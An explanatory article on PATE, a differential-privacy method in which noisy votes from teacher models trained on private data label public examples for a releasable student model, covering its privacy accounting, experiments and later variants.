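# PATE: Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles

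## How teacher models train a student without exposing private data

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) trains a machine-learning model on sensitive data, such as medical records, with a mathematical limit on what the model can reveal about the people in those data. The data holder splits the private data into many parts and trains a separate "teacher" model on each part. The teachers vote on labels for public examples, with random noise added to the vote counts, and a "student" model trains on the resulting labels. The data holder releases only the student.

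Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced PATE in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. Nicolas Papernot did the work at Google while he was a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University. Later literature usually dates the paper to 2017, when he and his co-authors presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations. It was one of three papers that won the conference's best paper award (ICLR, 2017).

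### Why a finished model can leak

A trained classifier is a long list of numbers, adjusted until the model does well on its training examples. Ideally, those numbers encode general patterns, such as "patients who smoke are more likely to have heart disease", rather than facts about one patient, such as "Jane Smith has heart disease" (Papernot and Goodfellow, 2018, *Privacy and machine learning*). Ordinary training does nothing to keep such facts out of the model.

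Researchers measure this leakage with membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Membership alone can reveal private information. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that Jane was in the training set learns her diagnosis. The attacks work because models are often slightly more confident on examples they have trained on. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, attacked diagnostic models for seven clinical datasets, training 200 models per dataset so that they could score each patient separately. On average, the attacks did little better than guessing, but they succeeded almost every time for a small group of patients. On a dermatology dataset, no patients were in this group when the model was a small network, but one in ten were when it was a large one.

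Language models can leak data more directly, by reproducing training text. The common test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), gives a model the first 50 tokens (word fragments) of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the next 50. Some passages are easy to guess, so a match does not always mean the model memorized the passage. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore counts a passage as extracted only if the model gives it a probability above a threshold set using comparable text from outside the training data.

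Removing names beforehand is a weak defence. Papernot and Goodfellow give the example of the Netflix Prize, for which the company released film ratings without names. Researchers still identified some of the raters by matching their scores with ratings they had posted publicly on the film site IMDb.

### Differential privacy, epsilon and delta

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined differential privacy in 2006. It is a property of the algorithm that processes the data, so it does not depend on guessing what an attacker already knows. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

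Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit.

An old survey technique illustrates ε and δ. A researcher asks Jane whether she has a certain illness, and Jane privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. Otherwise, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. She therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 if she is ill and 1/4 if she is well. The ratio between the two is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. Anyone who hears "yes" learns something about Jane but can't be sure she is ill, because the coin may have determined her answer. Now suppose that, through some fault, the researcher sees her true answer once in 100,000 surveys. No finite ε covers that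 event, so the guarantee needs a δ of 0.00001.

Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, a group that includes PATE's inventors, acknowledge in their 2017 review, *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*, that delta leaves room for PATE to reveal one or a few training records outright, with small probability. Epsilon needs care too, because its effect grows exponentially. One record can raise the probability of an output by about 11% at ε = 0.1, by a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, and by a factor of nearly 3,000 at ε = 8.

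PATE relies on two basic properties of differential privacy (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, *Differential Privacy*, 2024). Under composition, the privacy losses from successive releases add up, so a data holder can set a privacy budget (the maximum total epsilon) and stop releasing results when the total reaches it. Under post-processing immunity, anything computed from a private output without returning to the data is as private as that output. Differential privacy has become the standard definition of privacy, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has published guidelines for evaluating claims based on it.

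Differential privacy lets a model learn general patterns, which it must do to be useful. For example, if a model learns that smokers have a higher risk of heart disease, someone who knows that Jane smokes can infer that her risk is higher. They could infer the same if Jane had never been in the dataset.

### What the 2017 paper added to earlier work

Combining separately trained models to protect privacy was an established idea before PATE. In *Multiparty Differential Privacy via Aggregation of Locally Trained Classifiers* (Pathak, Rane and Raj, 2010), several organisations each train a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on their own data. A cryptographic protocol then averages the weights and adds noise, without revealing any organisation's model to the others. Unlike PATE, the scheme has no vote and no student. Because it averages weights, it also needs models whose weights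 correspond to one another, which rules out decision trees and mixtures of different model types.

Hamm, Cao and Belkin (2016), in *Learning Privately from Multiparty Data*, came much closer to PATE. In their design, an ensemble of local classifiers labels public data, and a new global classifier trains on those labels. They first tried a plain majority vote but found it too sensitive, because in the worst case, when the other classifiers split evenly on every example, replacing one classifier with its opposite flips every label. They dismissed adding noise to each vote as impractical because the noise would have to grow in proportion to the number of queries (requests to label one example). Instead, they trained the global classifier on the fraction of votes for each label, which one party among M can change by at most 1/M, and added noise to the finished classifier's weights. Their proof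 holds only for linear classifiers with a well-behaved convex loss, so it does not extend to neural networks.

Papernot and colleagues returned to the noisy vote that Hamm and colleagues had set aside, and made it practical by keeping the privacy loss small. Their student needs only a few hundred labels, and they count very little privacy loss for a label on which the teachers strongly agree. Because the noise is added to the votes before the student is trained, the privacy proof holds for any kind of teacher or student.

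### The design, step by step

The data holder first divides the private data into n non-overlapping parts and trains one teacher on each, using any method that suits the task. Exactly one teacher therefore trains on each record. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so with 250 teachers, each gets 240 images.

Next comes a public example x that needs a label. Each teacher predicts one label, and the data holder counts the votes, writing n_j(x) for the number of teachers that chose label j. Announcing the plain winner would be unsafe. If the two leading labels are level or one vote apart, a single teacher decides the result, and Jane's record may have decided that teacher's vote. So the data holder adds noise to every count before picking the winner:

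f(x) = argmax over j of { n_j(x) + Lap(1/γ) }

Here Lap(1/γ) is a fresh random draw from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around a sharp peak at zero. Its scale, 1/γ, is also the average size of the draw. This rule later became known as LNMax. In the main experiments γ was 0.05, so the noise moved each count up or down by 20 votes on average. The noise breaks ties at random, but according to a formula in the paper, any one rival label overtakes a label with a 150-vote lead only about once in 760 draws.

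A smaller γ means more noise and more privacy. Section 2.1 of the paper states the reverse, which is clearly a mistake, since the privacy theorem that follows bounds the privacy loss from one label at ε = 2γ. The factor of two arises because changing one vote lowers the old label's count by one and raises the new label's count by one.

The student receives only the winning label. Papernot and colleagues also tried giving it the ensemble's full set of probabilities, a technique called distillation. This improved accuracy, but too little to justify the extra privacy loss.

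The noisy vote already gives private answers, but PATE still trains a student for two reasons. First, each answer uses up some of the privacy budget, epsilon, so a public service that ran on the teachers would have to shut down after a limited number of queries. Second, the teachers were trained without privacy protection, so an attacker who could inspect their parameters might find Jane's record there. The student trains only on public examples and noisy labels, so by post-processing immunity its parameters are as private as those labels. An attacker who inspects them can at worst recover the labels. Users can query the student any number of times with no further privacy loss, because no query reaches the private data. Once the student is trained, the data holder can delete the teachers.

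PATE's privacy guarantee does not cover the people in the student's training examples, so those examples must be truly public. This requirement later drew objections.

### Whose data the guarantee covers

The formal definition of privacy in the 2017 paper concerns a change to one training example, but the proof also covers replacing all of one teacher's data. Papernot and colleagues assume that changing a single example could make the teacher vote differently on every query, so the same epsilon applies however many of that teacher's examples change.

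How the data holder splits the records therefore affects privacy. If all of Jane's records go to the same teacher, the full guarantee covers everything the data holder knows about her. If each part contains one hospital's data, the full guarantee covers each hospital. But if the data holder assigns records at random, Jane's may reach several teachers and influence several votes. The standard rule for groups then multiplies epsilon by the number of parts that hold her records, provided that epsilon holds for every possible dataset. If three parts hold her records, ε = 1 becomes ε = 3, and the permitted ratio between probabilities rises from about 2.7 to about 20. Delta also increases.

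This happens easily with medical data. One mammography collection studied by Knolle and colleagues has 480,323 images from 23,253 patients, or about 20 per patient. If the images were split at random among 250 teachers, a patient with 20 images would have data in about 19 of them. Knolle and colleagues also trained models with differential privacy for single records. At ε = 1, some patients were easier to detect than the record-level guarantee would allow, so they recommend protecting each patient instead. Those models used noisy training rather than PATE, but counting records instead of people causes the same problem in both. In PATE, grouping the records by patient before splitting them avoids the problem, provided the data include patient identifiers.

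### The 2017 experiments

The main tests used MNIST and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, with 250 teachers for each. Individual teachers averaged 83.86% accuracy on MNIST and 83.18% on SVHN, while their noisy vote reached 93.18% and 87.79%. Two further tests used random forests (ensembles of decision trees) for both the teachers and the student. One predicted from census records (the Adult dataset) whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other predicted whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days.

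| Dataset | Queries | ε | δ | Student accuracy | Non-private model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 2.04 | 10⁻⁵ | 98.00% | 99.18% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 8.03 | 10⁻⁵ | 98.10% | 99.18% |
| SVHN | 500 | 5.04 | 10⁻⁶ | 82.72% | 92.80% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.19 | 10⁻⁶ | 90.66% | 92.80% |
| Adult | 500 | 2.66 | 10⁻⁵ | 83% | 85% |
| Diabetes | 500 | 1.44 | 10⁻⁵ | 93.94% | 93.81% |

The MNIST result was a clear advance for its time. The main alternative, DP-SGD, which adds noise to every training step, had reached 97% at ε = 8, though from a weaker starting model. The extra 900 labels in the second MNIST row raised ε from 2.04 to 8.03 but improved accuracy only from 98.00% to 98.10%, or one more correct image out of the 1,000 tested.

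The results were worse on SVHN. The student needed 1,000 labels to come within about two points of the non-private model's accuracy, which resulted in an ε of 8.19. At that ε, one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 3,600. This is a weak worst-case guarantee, though the real exposure was probably much smaller.

The random forest results are useful mainly as evidence that the method does not depend on neural networks or images. On the Adult data, the student's accuracy was 83%, compared with about 76% for a model that always predicts income below the threshold, since roughly three-quarters of the people earn less than that. On Diabetes, the private student beat the non-private model by 0.13 percentage points, or about eight of the 6,352 test patients, which is well within chance.

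Two details in the paper may confuse anyone reproducing these numbers. The paper gives the privacy loss for a single MNIST or SVHN label as ε = 0.05, but its own theorem yields 0.1, the value that Papernot and Goodfellow use in their instructions for the code. It also reports Laplace noise of scale 0.05 for the random forests, which would almost never change the result of a vote. Most likely γ was 0.05 and the scale was 20, as in the other tests.

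#### How many teachers

More teachers allow more noise. Noise of scale 20 is small beside a lead of 150 votes, but with only 10 teachers even a unanimous vote is a lead of 10, and any one rival label would overtake it about 38% of the time. But each additional teacher leaves less data for the others, and eventually they become too inaccurate to agree. Papernot and colleagues compared ensembles of 10, 100 and 250 teachers. At 250, the average vote gap between the top label and the runner-up was still more than 60% of the number of teachers, so the loss of individual accuracy was worth it. They expected tasks with many possible labels to need even more teachers. The amount of data per teacher may be the limiting factor for a data holder with a few thousand records, since 250 teachers would get only a dozen or so examples each.

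#### Why so few labels were enough

The MNIST student reached 98.00% accuracy, although the teachers' vote that supplied its labels was right about 93% of the time. It could do better than its labels because it also trained on unlabelled images, an approach called semi-supervised learning. Papernot and colleagues gave it 9,000 public images, with labels for 100 of them. Images of the same digit resemble one another, so the student can learn from the unlabelled ones roughly where one group ends and the next begins. A few labels can then be enough to identify the groups, and a few wrong ones do limited damage.

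Papernot and colleagues trained the student as the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where a generator produces fake images and the discriminator tries to spot them. The student had one output for each of the ten digits and an eleventh for fakes. It was trained to assign a labelled image to its own class, an unlabelled real image to any of the ten digit classes, and a generated image to the eleventh. This let the student learn from unlabelled images without adding to the privacy loss. Papernot and colleagues admitted that nobody had a formal explanation of why this worked so well.

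PATE also describes earlier attempts to reduce the number of labels the student needs from the teachers. The best was to have the teachers label the images on which the student was least confident. This raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points for the same number of queries, but semi-supervised learning did better. PATE warns that semi-supervised learning might do worse on data such as medical records, where the categories are not designed to look distinct. The Adult and Diabetes experiments do not test this, because those students trained only on their 500 labelled examples, without unlabelled data.

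In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) replaced the adversarial network with virtual adversarial training, which penalises a student whose predictions change when its input changes very slightly. This method also works on unlabelled examples, and they found it better for tasks with many classes, including a character-recognition problem with 150 classes.

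## Measuring the privacy cost of each teacher vote

To state an epsilon for the student, the data holder needs a bound on the privacy loss from one noisy vote and a way to combine the losses from hundreds of votes.

One teacher can change two vote counts by one each, so an LNMax query has a privacy loss of at most ε = 2γ, with δ = 0. At γ = 0.05, this bound is 0.1 per query, and simple addition gives ε = 10 for 100 queries and ε = 100 for 1,000.

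These totals are too pessimistic, because they assume that every answer leaks the maximum amount and that all the leaks point the same way. In practice, the noise makes some answers favour the true version of Jane's record and others the false one, so the losses partly cancel. The strong composition theorem, which dates from 2010, takes advantage of this in exchange for a small delta. For T queries, Papernot and colleagues give the result as

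ε = 4Tγ² + 2γ√(2T ln(1/δ))

This gives ε = 5.80 for the 100 MNIST queries at δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 26.6 for the 1,000 SVHN queries at δ = 10⁻⁶ (the paper gives "≈ 26"). An ε of 26.6 would let one record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than 300 billion, which is no meaningful privacy guarantee, so PATE needed a tighter analysis of the privacy cost.

### The moments accountant

Strong composition uses only the worst possible loss from each query. The moments accountant, which three of PATE's authors had helped to develop for DP-SGD in 2016, also takes into account how likely each loss is. If the output is o, the privacy loss is

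c(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] )

Because the output is random, so is the loss. For each of several whole numbers l, called orders, the accountant records

α(l) = ln E[exp(l · c(o))]

where E is the average over outputs from D. A higher order gives more weight to rare outputs that reveal a lot. The values of α(l) for successive queries add up, and the total converts to an ordinary guarantee:

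ε = (total α(l) + ln(1/δ)) / l

The data holder calculates this for every order and keeps the smallest ε.

For LNMax, α(l) is at most 2γ²l(l + 1), however the teachers vote. This data-independent bound alone lowers ε only a little, from 5.80 to 5.30 for MNIST and from 26.6 to 21.9 for SVHN. Taking the actual votes into account lowers ε further, to the published values of 2.04 for MNIST and 8.19 for SVHN.

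### Why agreement makes a vote cheap

If nearly all teachers label an image "7", the noisy vote would almost certainly return "7" with or without Jane's record, so the answer reveals almost nothing about her. Papernot and colleagues turned this intuition into a data-dependent bound in two steps.

The first step limits q, the probability that the noise makes any label other than the top one win. Writing g_j for the vote gap between the top label and label j,

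q ≤ sum over the other labels j of (2 + γg_j) / (4 exp(γg_j))

The second step converts q into a cost:

α(l) ≤ ln[ (1 − q) · ((1 − q) / (1 − e^(2γ)q))^l + q · e^(2γl) ]

The first term inside the logarithm covers the expected winner. Changing Jane's record can multiply the probability of an upset by at most e^(2γ), so if q is tiny, the winner's probability barely changes. The second term covers upsets, which can reveal as much as the simple bound allows but occur with probability at most q. The formula holds only when q is below 1/(1 + e^(2γ)), or 0.475 at γ = 0.05. The data holder always uses the smaller of the two bounds.

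Take 250 teachers, ten labels, γ = 0.05 and order 8, with all the votes going to two labels.

| | Clear vote | Close vote |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the top two labels | 200 and 50 | 130 and 120 |
| Bound on q | 0.0024 | 0.405 |
| Data-dependent bound on α(8) | 0.005 | 0.68 |
| Data-independent bound on α(8) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Cost counted | 0.005 | 0.36 |

In the clear vote, the runner-up contributes 0.0013 to q, and the eight labels with no votes together contribute 0.0011. Changing Jane's record can lower the winner's probability from 0.9976 to 0.9973 at worst. The privacy loss is about 70 times as large in the close vote. For the close vote, the data-dependent formula gives a larger loss than the formula that ignores the votes, so the data holder uses the latter's value of 0.36.

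A hundred clear votes have a total α(8) of 0.496, which converts to ε = (0.496 + 11.51)/8 = 1.50 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If ten of them were close instead, ε would rise to 1.94, and those ten would account for about nine-tenths of the total α(8).

Most of the 1.50 comes from the term ln(1/δ)/l, which does not depend on the votes. It equals 1.44 at order 8, the highest order that Papernot and colleagues used in 2017, so they could not have obtained a lower ε at this δ. Their figure for the Diabetes experiment, with 500 queries, was 1.44. The teachers there probably agreed so strongly that the votes added almost nothing to ε, and higher orders would have given a smaller value. For the hundred clear votes, going up to order 32 would reduce ε from 1.50 to about 0.56.

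### Gaussian noise and Rényi differential privacy

In their 2018 paper, Papernot and colleagues replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The new rule, GNMax, is

f(x) = argmax over j of { n_j(x) + N(0, σ²) }

Gaussian noise produces very large values less often than Laplace noise does. This matters most when there are many labels, because each label's vote count gets its own noise, and a large value might push any of them past the label with the most votes.

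The change meant redoing the privacy analysis. Laplace noise puts a fixed ceiling of 2γ on the privacy loss from one vote, and the 2017 proof depends on that ceiling. The standard analysis of Gaussian noise provides no such ceiling. Papernot and colleagues therefore worked with Rényi differential privacy (RDP), which Ilya Mironov had introduced in 2017. It compares the output distributions P and Q, from neighbouring datasets D and D′, by their Rényi divergence of order λ:

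D_λ(P‖Q) = (1/(λ − 1)) · ln E over x from Q of [ (P(x)/Q(x))^λ ]

An algorithm is (λ, ε)-RDP if this divergence is at most ε for every neighbouring pair. RDP is closely related to the moments accountant. Dividing α(l) by l gives the RDP ε at order λ = l + 1, so the 0.36 in the example becomes 0.045 at order 9. RDP ε values at the same order add up, and adding ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1) to the total converts it to the ε of (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

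The RDP bound for GNMax is λ/σ² per query, because each of the two changed counts contributes λ/(2σ²). This bound would hold even if the data holder published every noisy count instead of just the winning label. Lebensold, Precup and Balle (2024) analysed the winner directly in *On the Privacy of Selection Mechanisms with Gaussian Noise*, and showed that Gaussian noise gives a guarantee with no delta if the counts have a fixed range, as teacher votes do. (Their theorem prints a ratio of probabilities as ε, which should be its logarithm.) With 250 teachers, two labels and σ = 40, their bound is ε ≈ 0.16 per answer. That could be useful for a handful of answers, but PATE needs hundreds. Over 100 answers at δ = 10⁻⁵, their bound grows to about 9, while the RDP bound gives 1.76.

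The data-dependent analysis follows the same two steps as before. Proposition 7 of the 2018 paper limits the probability of an upset:

q ≤ ½ · sum over the other labels j of erfc(g_j / 2σ)

Here erfc is the complementary error function, which measures the area in the tails of a Gaussian curve. A second theorem converts q into an RDP bound. It uses the algorithm's RDP guarantees at two higher orders, rather than the fixed ceiling, to limit the privacy loss from rare, revealing outputs. The bound approaches zero as q does, and the data holder again uses the smaller of this bound and the data-independent one.

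For two students trained on Glyph, a character-recognition task with 150 classes, the data-dependent analysis gave ε = 2.03 and ε = 0.837 at δ = 10⁻⁸, where standard composition would have given 8.42 and 10.14.

#### How much the Gaussian noise helps

The 2018 paper overstates the difference between Laplace and Gaussian noise. For a gap of 4σ between two vote counts, it puts the chance that noise reverses their order at about e⁻⁴ (0.018) with Laplace noise and e⁻¹⁶ (about one in ten million) with Gaussian noise. These estimates ignore that both counts receive noise, which doubles the variance of their difference. Proposition 7 gives 0.0023 for Gaussian noise. For Laplace noise, the 2017 formula gives 0.027 if the scale is σ and 0.0067 if the standard deviation is σ. Gaussian noise therefore makes a reversal about 12 or 3 times less likely, respectively, rather than 160,000 times. The advantage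 grows quickly with the gap, reaching a factor of about 5,000 at 8σ when the standard deviations are equal.

A fairer comparison holds the privacy cost fixed. By the data-independent bounds in the two papers, Laplace noise with γ = 0.05 has the same privacy cost as Gaussian noise with σ = 14.1, although the Gaussian noise has half the standard deviation. At these settings, Laplace noise overturns a lead of 57 votes with probability 0.070, compared with 0.0022 for Gaussian noise. Part of the Gaussian noise's advantage comes from the looseness of the 2017 bound for Laplace noise. Calculating the Rényi divergence directly roughly halves the privacy cost of Laplace noise at order 9.

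*Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues, including Papernot, 2025) removed that discrepancy by using the same numerical accounting method for every kind of noise. It tested a family of distributions that includes both Laplace and Gaussian noise on the teachers' votes from the 2017 MNIST and SVHN experiments. At equal privacy, Laplace and Gaussian noise produced almost equally accurate labels, and distributions with much thinner tails than the Gaussian did slightly worse. In simulated votes, noise close to Gaussian was near-optimal when the teachers' top label was correct.

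Gaussian noise is therefore a sound default, but with ten labels, choosing it over Laplace noise seems to matter much less than the 2018 illustration implies. Rinberg and colleagues compared data-independent guarantees, which leave out the stronger guarantees possible when teachers agree. They also did not test a task with as many labels as Glyph, where Papernot and colleagues found that GNMax gave stronger privacy than LNMax at the same accuracy.

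### Why epsilon itself can leak

A data-dependent ε is calculated from private votes, so publishing it can reveal something about them. Suppose an attacker knows every record except Jane's and has narrowed hers to two possibilities. With the first, her teacher votes with the majority in all hundred of the clear votes above, so each splits 200 to 50 and ε is 1.501. With the second, her teacher votes for the runner-up each time, so each splits 199 to 51 and ε is 1.506. An attacker who saw the exact ε would know which record is Jane's.

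In 2017, Papernot and colleagues acknowledged this problem but reported their epsilons without noise. They estimated that the noise needed would have a scale below 0.5 for MNIST and below 1.0 for SVHN. Noise with a scale of 0.5 would not be negligible relative to the reported MNIST epsilon of 2.04.

Hiding the largest change that one teacher could cause in any possible dataset would take far too much noise, because one teacher's vote might change on every query. Hiding only the largest change possible from the actual votes (the local sensitivity) would take less, but the amount of noise would then reveal information about the votes.

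The 2018 paper uses a compromise called smooth sensitivity, which Kobbi Nissim, Sofya Raskhodnikova and Adam Smith introduced in 2007:

SS(D) = max over d ≥ 0 of e^(−βd) · (largest local sensitivity within d changes of D)

Here one change means one teacher voting differently, and β controls how quickly a dataset's influence fades with distance. A single change can alter SS(D) by a factor of at most e^β, so the amount of noise reveals little about any one vote. SS(D) is small when the teachers agree strongly, because many of them would have to change their votes before epsilon became sensitive to any one vote.

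For MNIST, the votes had an expected RDP cost of 1.18 at order 14, which Papernot and colleagues converted to ε = 2.00. Publishing a noisy version of that figure is another release of private information and costs a further 0.52. The published value would therefore be 2.52 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.385. The same procedure gave these results for the other tasks:

| Task | ε before publication | ε with publication cost | Standard deviation of noise |
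|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.00 | 2.52 | 0.385 |
| SVHN | 4.96 | 5.45 | 0.350 |
| Adult | 1.68 | 2.09 | 0.263 |
| Glyph, one round | 2.07 | 2.29 | 0.152 |
| Glyph, two rounds | 0.837 | 1.00 | 0.081 |

Publication raises epsilon by 10% to 26%. The MNIST figures are also slightly too low, because the calculation divides ln(1/δ) by 14 instead of the 13 that the paper's conversion theorem requires. The corrected values are 2.07 and 2.59.

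#### Settings chosen by looking at the data

Papernot and colleagues describe these results as somewhat optimistic because they chose some of the settings with full access to the private data. For example, they set the multiplier for the published noise (6.23 for MNIST) to minimise the total privacy loss plus two standard deviations of the noise. They also chose the voting settings, including the noise levels, by grid search, and the reported epsilons do not include any privacy loss from that search.

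They suggest rules of thumb that avoid some of this tuning, though the rules do not cover the voting settings. For a target of ε = 2 on MNIST, the rules give an order of about 12.5, a β of about 0.032 and a multiplier between 5.2 and 10.4. The tuned values were 14, 0.0329 and 6.23, so looking at the data probably made little difference to this part of the calculation.

#### Testing epsilon against a budget

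Random noise is as likely to lower the published epsilon as to raise it. *Generalized PTR* (2023) objects that the published figure can therefore be smaller than the real privacy cost, and then it is not a valid guarantee for the labels. Readers can't easily correct for this, because the standard deviation of the noise also depends on the votes, and publishing it would require further privacy analysis. A more basic difficulty is that a data-dependent epsilon describes only the data holder's own dataset, while differential privacy requires a bound that holds for every possible dataset.

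The proposed remedy adapts an older method, propose-test-release (PTR). The data holder fixes a privacy budget ε′ in advance, computes a noisy estimate of the privacy loss, and adds enough to the estimate to make it an upper bound with high probability. If the result is within the budget, the data holder releases the student, and otherwise releases nothing. The procedure is (ε′ + ε̂, δ)-differentially private for every dataset, where ε̂ is the privacy loss from the test. If the teachers disagree too much, the data holder may train the whole ensemble and have no student to release.

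In an MNIST experiment with 400 teachers and 200 labels, this procedure gave strongly agreeing teachers a guarantee between the data-independent epsilon and the data-dependent one, which cannot be published. On images on which the teachers disagreed, it still did well when little noise was added to the votes, but the data-independent bound was better with more noise.

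## Changes to the vote: selective answers, individual budgets and language models

Close votes cause the largest privacy loss and produce the least reliable labels. A data holder can avoid much of this loss by leaving those examples unlabelled, and in 2018 Papernot and colleagues worked out how to do this privately.

### Answering only when the teachers agree

The data holder can't just look at the votes and skip the close ones. If Jane's record decides whether a vote counts as close, the presence or absence of a label reveals something about her. Confident-GNMax therefore adds noise to this decision too:

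1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the highest vote count.
2. If the result reaches a threshold T, run GNMax with less noise (σ₂) and give the student the label.
3. Otherwise, give no label, and the student discards the example.

One teacher can change the highest count by at most one, so each check adds λ/(2σ₁²) to the RDP privacy loss. This applies to every example, including the skipped ones, so the loss per check has to be small. On MNIST, with σ₁ = 150 and σ₂ = 40, it is about 1/28 of the data-independent bound on the loss from an answer.

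So much noise makes the check unreliable for any single example. With the MNIST settings of 250 teachers and T = 200, a unanimous vote passes 63% of the time, a 200–50 vote 50%, and a 130–120 vote 32%. For SVHN and Adult, T was 300, more than the number of teachers, so even a unanimous vote passed only about 40% of the time. The check still improves the mix of labels, and a data holder with plenty of public examples can do without some good ones.

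Interactive-GNMax also avoids paying for labels that the student can already predict. The student gives each label j a probability p_j(x), and the data holder, with M teachers, checks whether

max over j of { n_j(x) − M · p_j(x) } + N(0, σ₁²) ≥ T

Suppose 4,500 of 5,000 teachers vote for "A", with T = 3,500 and σ₁ = 2,000. If the student gives "A" a probability of 0.9, the difference is zero and the example passes about 4% of the time. If the student gives "A" a probability of 0.1, the difference is 4,000 and the example passes about 60% of the time.

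When an example fails the check but the student is confident, the student trains on its own prediction. This adds no privacy loss because of post-processing immunity. The check comes first so that a confidently wrong student may get the teachers' label before it reinforces its mistake. A new student has no useful predictions, so training starts with Confident-GNMax and switches to Interactive-GNMax later.

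#### The Glyph experiment

The 2017 tests had at most ten labels and fairly clean data. The Glyph dataset has 150 symbols, shown in small images generated from more than 500,000 computer fonts. At least 10% of the images have the wrong label, and some symbols are five times as common as others. Papernot and colleagues divided about 65 million images among 5,000 teachers, or 13,000 each.

| Voting rule | Labels given | ε (δ = 10⁻⁸) | Student accuracy |
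|---|---|---|---|
| LNMax | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% |
| Confident-GNMax | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% |
| Interactive-GNMax, two rounds | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% |
| No privacy | – | – | 82.2% |

(These figures come from the paper's results table. Its running text gives 73.5% at ε = 1.02 for Confident-GNMax, and 10,422 labels for the two-round student.)

Confident-GNMax supplied more than twice as many labels as LNMax at less than half the epsilon. The threshold check probably explains only part of this improvement, because the noise also changed from Laplace to Gaussian. The threshold T was also low, at 1,000, so an example with 2,000 of the 5,000 votes for its top label passed 98% of the time, and only about a tenth of the 12,000 examples went unanswered.

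The two-round student was 2.3 points less accurate than the Confident-GNMax student, but one record could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 2.3, down from 7.6. Its stricter checks used between a third and a half of the privacy budget.

On the older datasets, Confident-GNMax improved both privacy and accuracy. For example, the SVHN student reached 91.6% accuracy at ε = 4.96, compared with 90.7% at ε = 8.19 with LNMax.

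#### What happens to rare cases

Even the best Glyph student was almost seven percentage points less accurate than the non-private model. Papernot and colleagues suspect that uneven class sizes and wrong labels caused this gap. A student needs many more queries to collect enough labels for uncommon symbols, and teachers tend to disagree about unusual images.

On Glyph, skipping disputed images is often the right choice, because many of them are mislabelled. In medical data, however, a disputed example may be a case of a rare disease. If a hospital has records of 100 patients with a certain condition and splits all its records at random among 250 teachers, about two-thirds of the teachers will have no patient with that condition. At most 83 or so can then recognise it, so the number of correct votes will fall far short of a threshold of 200. The student will usually learn nothing about such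 patients, though without the check it would probably learn a wrong label for them. A single model trained on all the records would at least have had all 100 cases to learn from.

The Glyph results aren't enough to judge how serious this problem is, because Papernot and colleagues had already removed the rarest symbols, whose images were nearly all mislabelled. Overall accuracy can also be high even when accuracy on the remaining uncommon symbols is poor.

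### Different budgets for different people

Ordinary PATE gives everyone the same privacy budget (epsilon), so the most cautious person in the dataset sets the limit for all. *Individualized PATE* (Mühl, Rinberg, Boenisch and colleagues, 2022) proposed two ways to give people different budgets. In both, labelling stops as soon as any group's budget runs out.

Upsampling copies the records of people with larger privacy budgets and gives the copies to different teachers. Each teacher still gets the same amount of data, so the number of teachers grows, and the data holder raises the noise and the threshold in proportion. Weighting gives each record to only one teacher and trains each teacher on records from people who share the same budget. Votes from teachers whose data have a larger budget count for more, and the weights average one.

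If Jane's record can move a vote count by w, because it has w copies or its teacher has weight w, her RDP privacy loss is w²λ/σ² per label. Doubling w quadruples the loss because it doubles both how strongly a given noisy count points to the true record and how far the typical count lies in the direction that reveals it. With copies, the worst case is that all w teachers switch together from one label to another.

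Suppose half of the people have a budget of ε = log 2 (0.69) and half have log 8 (2.08), using natural logarithms. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 match this ratio of one to three. For each label, the RDP privacy loss is then a quarter of that in ordinary PATE for the half with the smaller budget, and 2.25 times as large for the other half. These losses differ by a factor of nine, but after conversion to ε they differ by a factor of roughly three, so both budgets run out at about the same time.

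Mühl and colleagues tested this on MNIST, using 250 teachers in the ordinary and weighted versions. Ordinary PATE produced 257 labels when everyone had a budget of log 2. The table gives the number of labels when some people chose a higher budget.

| Higher budget | Share of records with it | Upsampling | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| log 4 | 25% | 158 | 433 |
| log 4 | 50% | 237 | 492 |
| log 4 | 75% | 326 | 564 |
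| log 8 | 25% | 231 | 474 |
| log 8 | 50% | 414 | 890 |
| log 8 | 75% | 636 | 1,163 |
| log 16 | 25% | 308 | 648 |
| log 16 | 50% | 623 | 1,239 |
| log 16 | 75% | 1,038 | 1,787 |

Weighting helped in every case. With half of the records at a budget of log 8, it raised the student's accuracy from 88.7% to 94.68%. The 890 labels are attributed to upsampling in one figure caption, but to weighting in the table and text. Upsampling produced fewer labels than ordinary PATE in three of the nine cases, although the paper's discussion describes both methods as constantly better. But in a separate MNIST test with three groups, at budgets of 1, 2 and 3, upsampling produced 1,333 labels and ordinary PATE produced 365.

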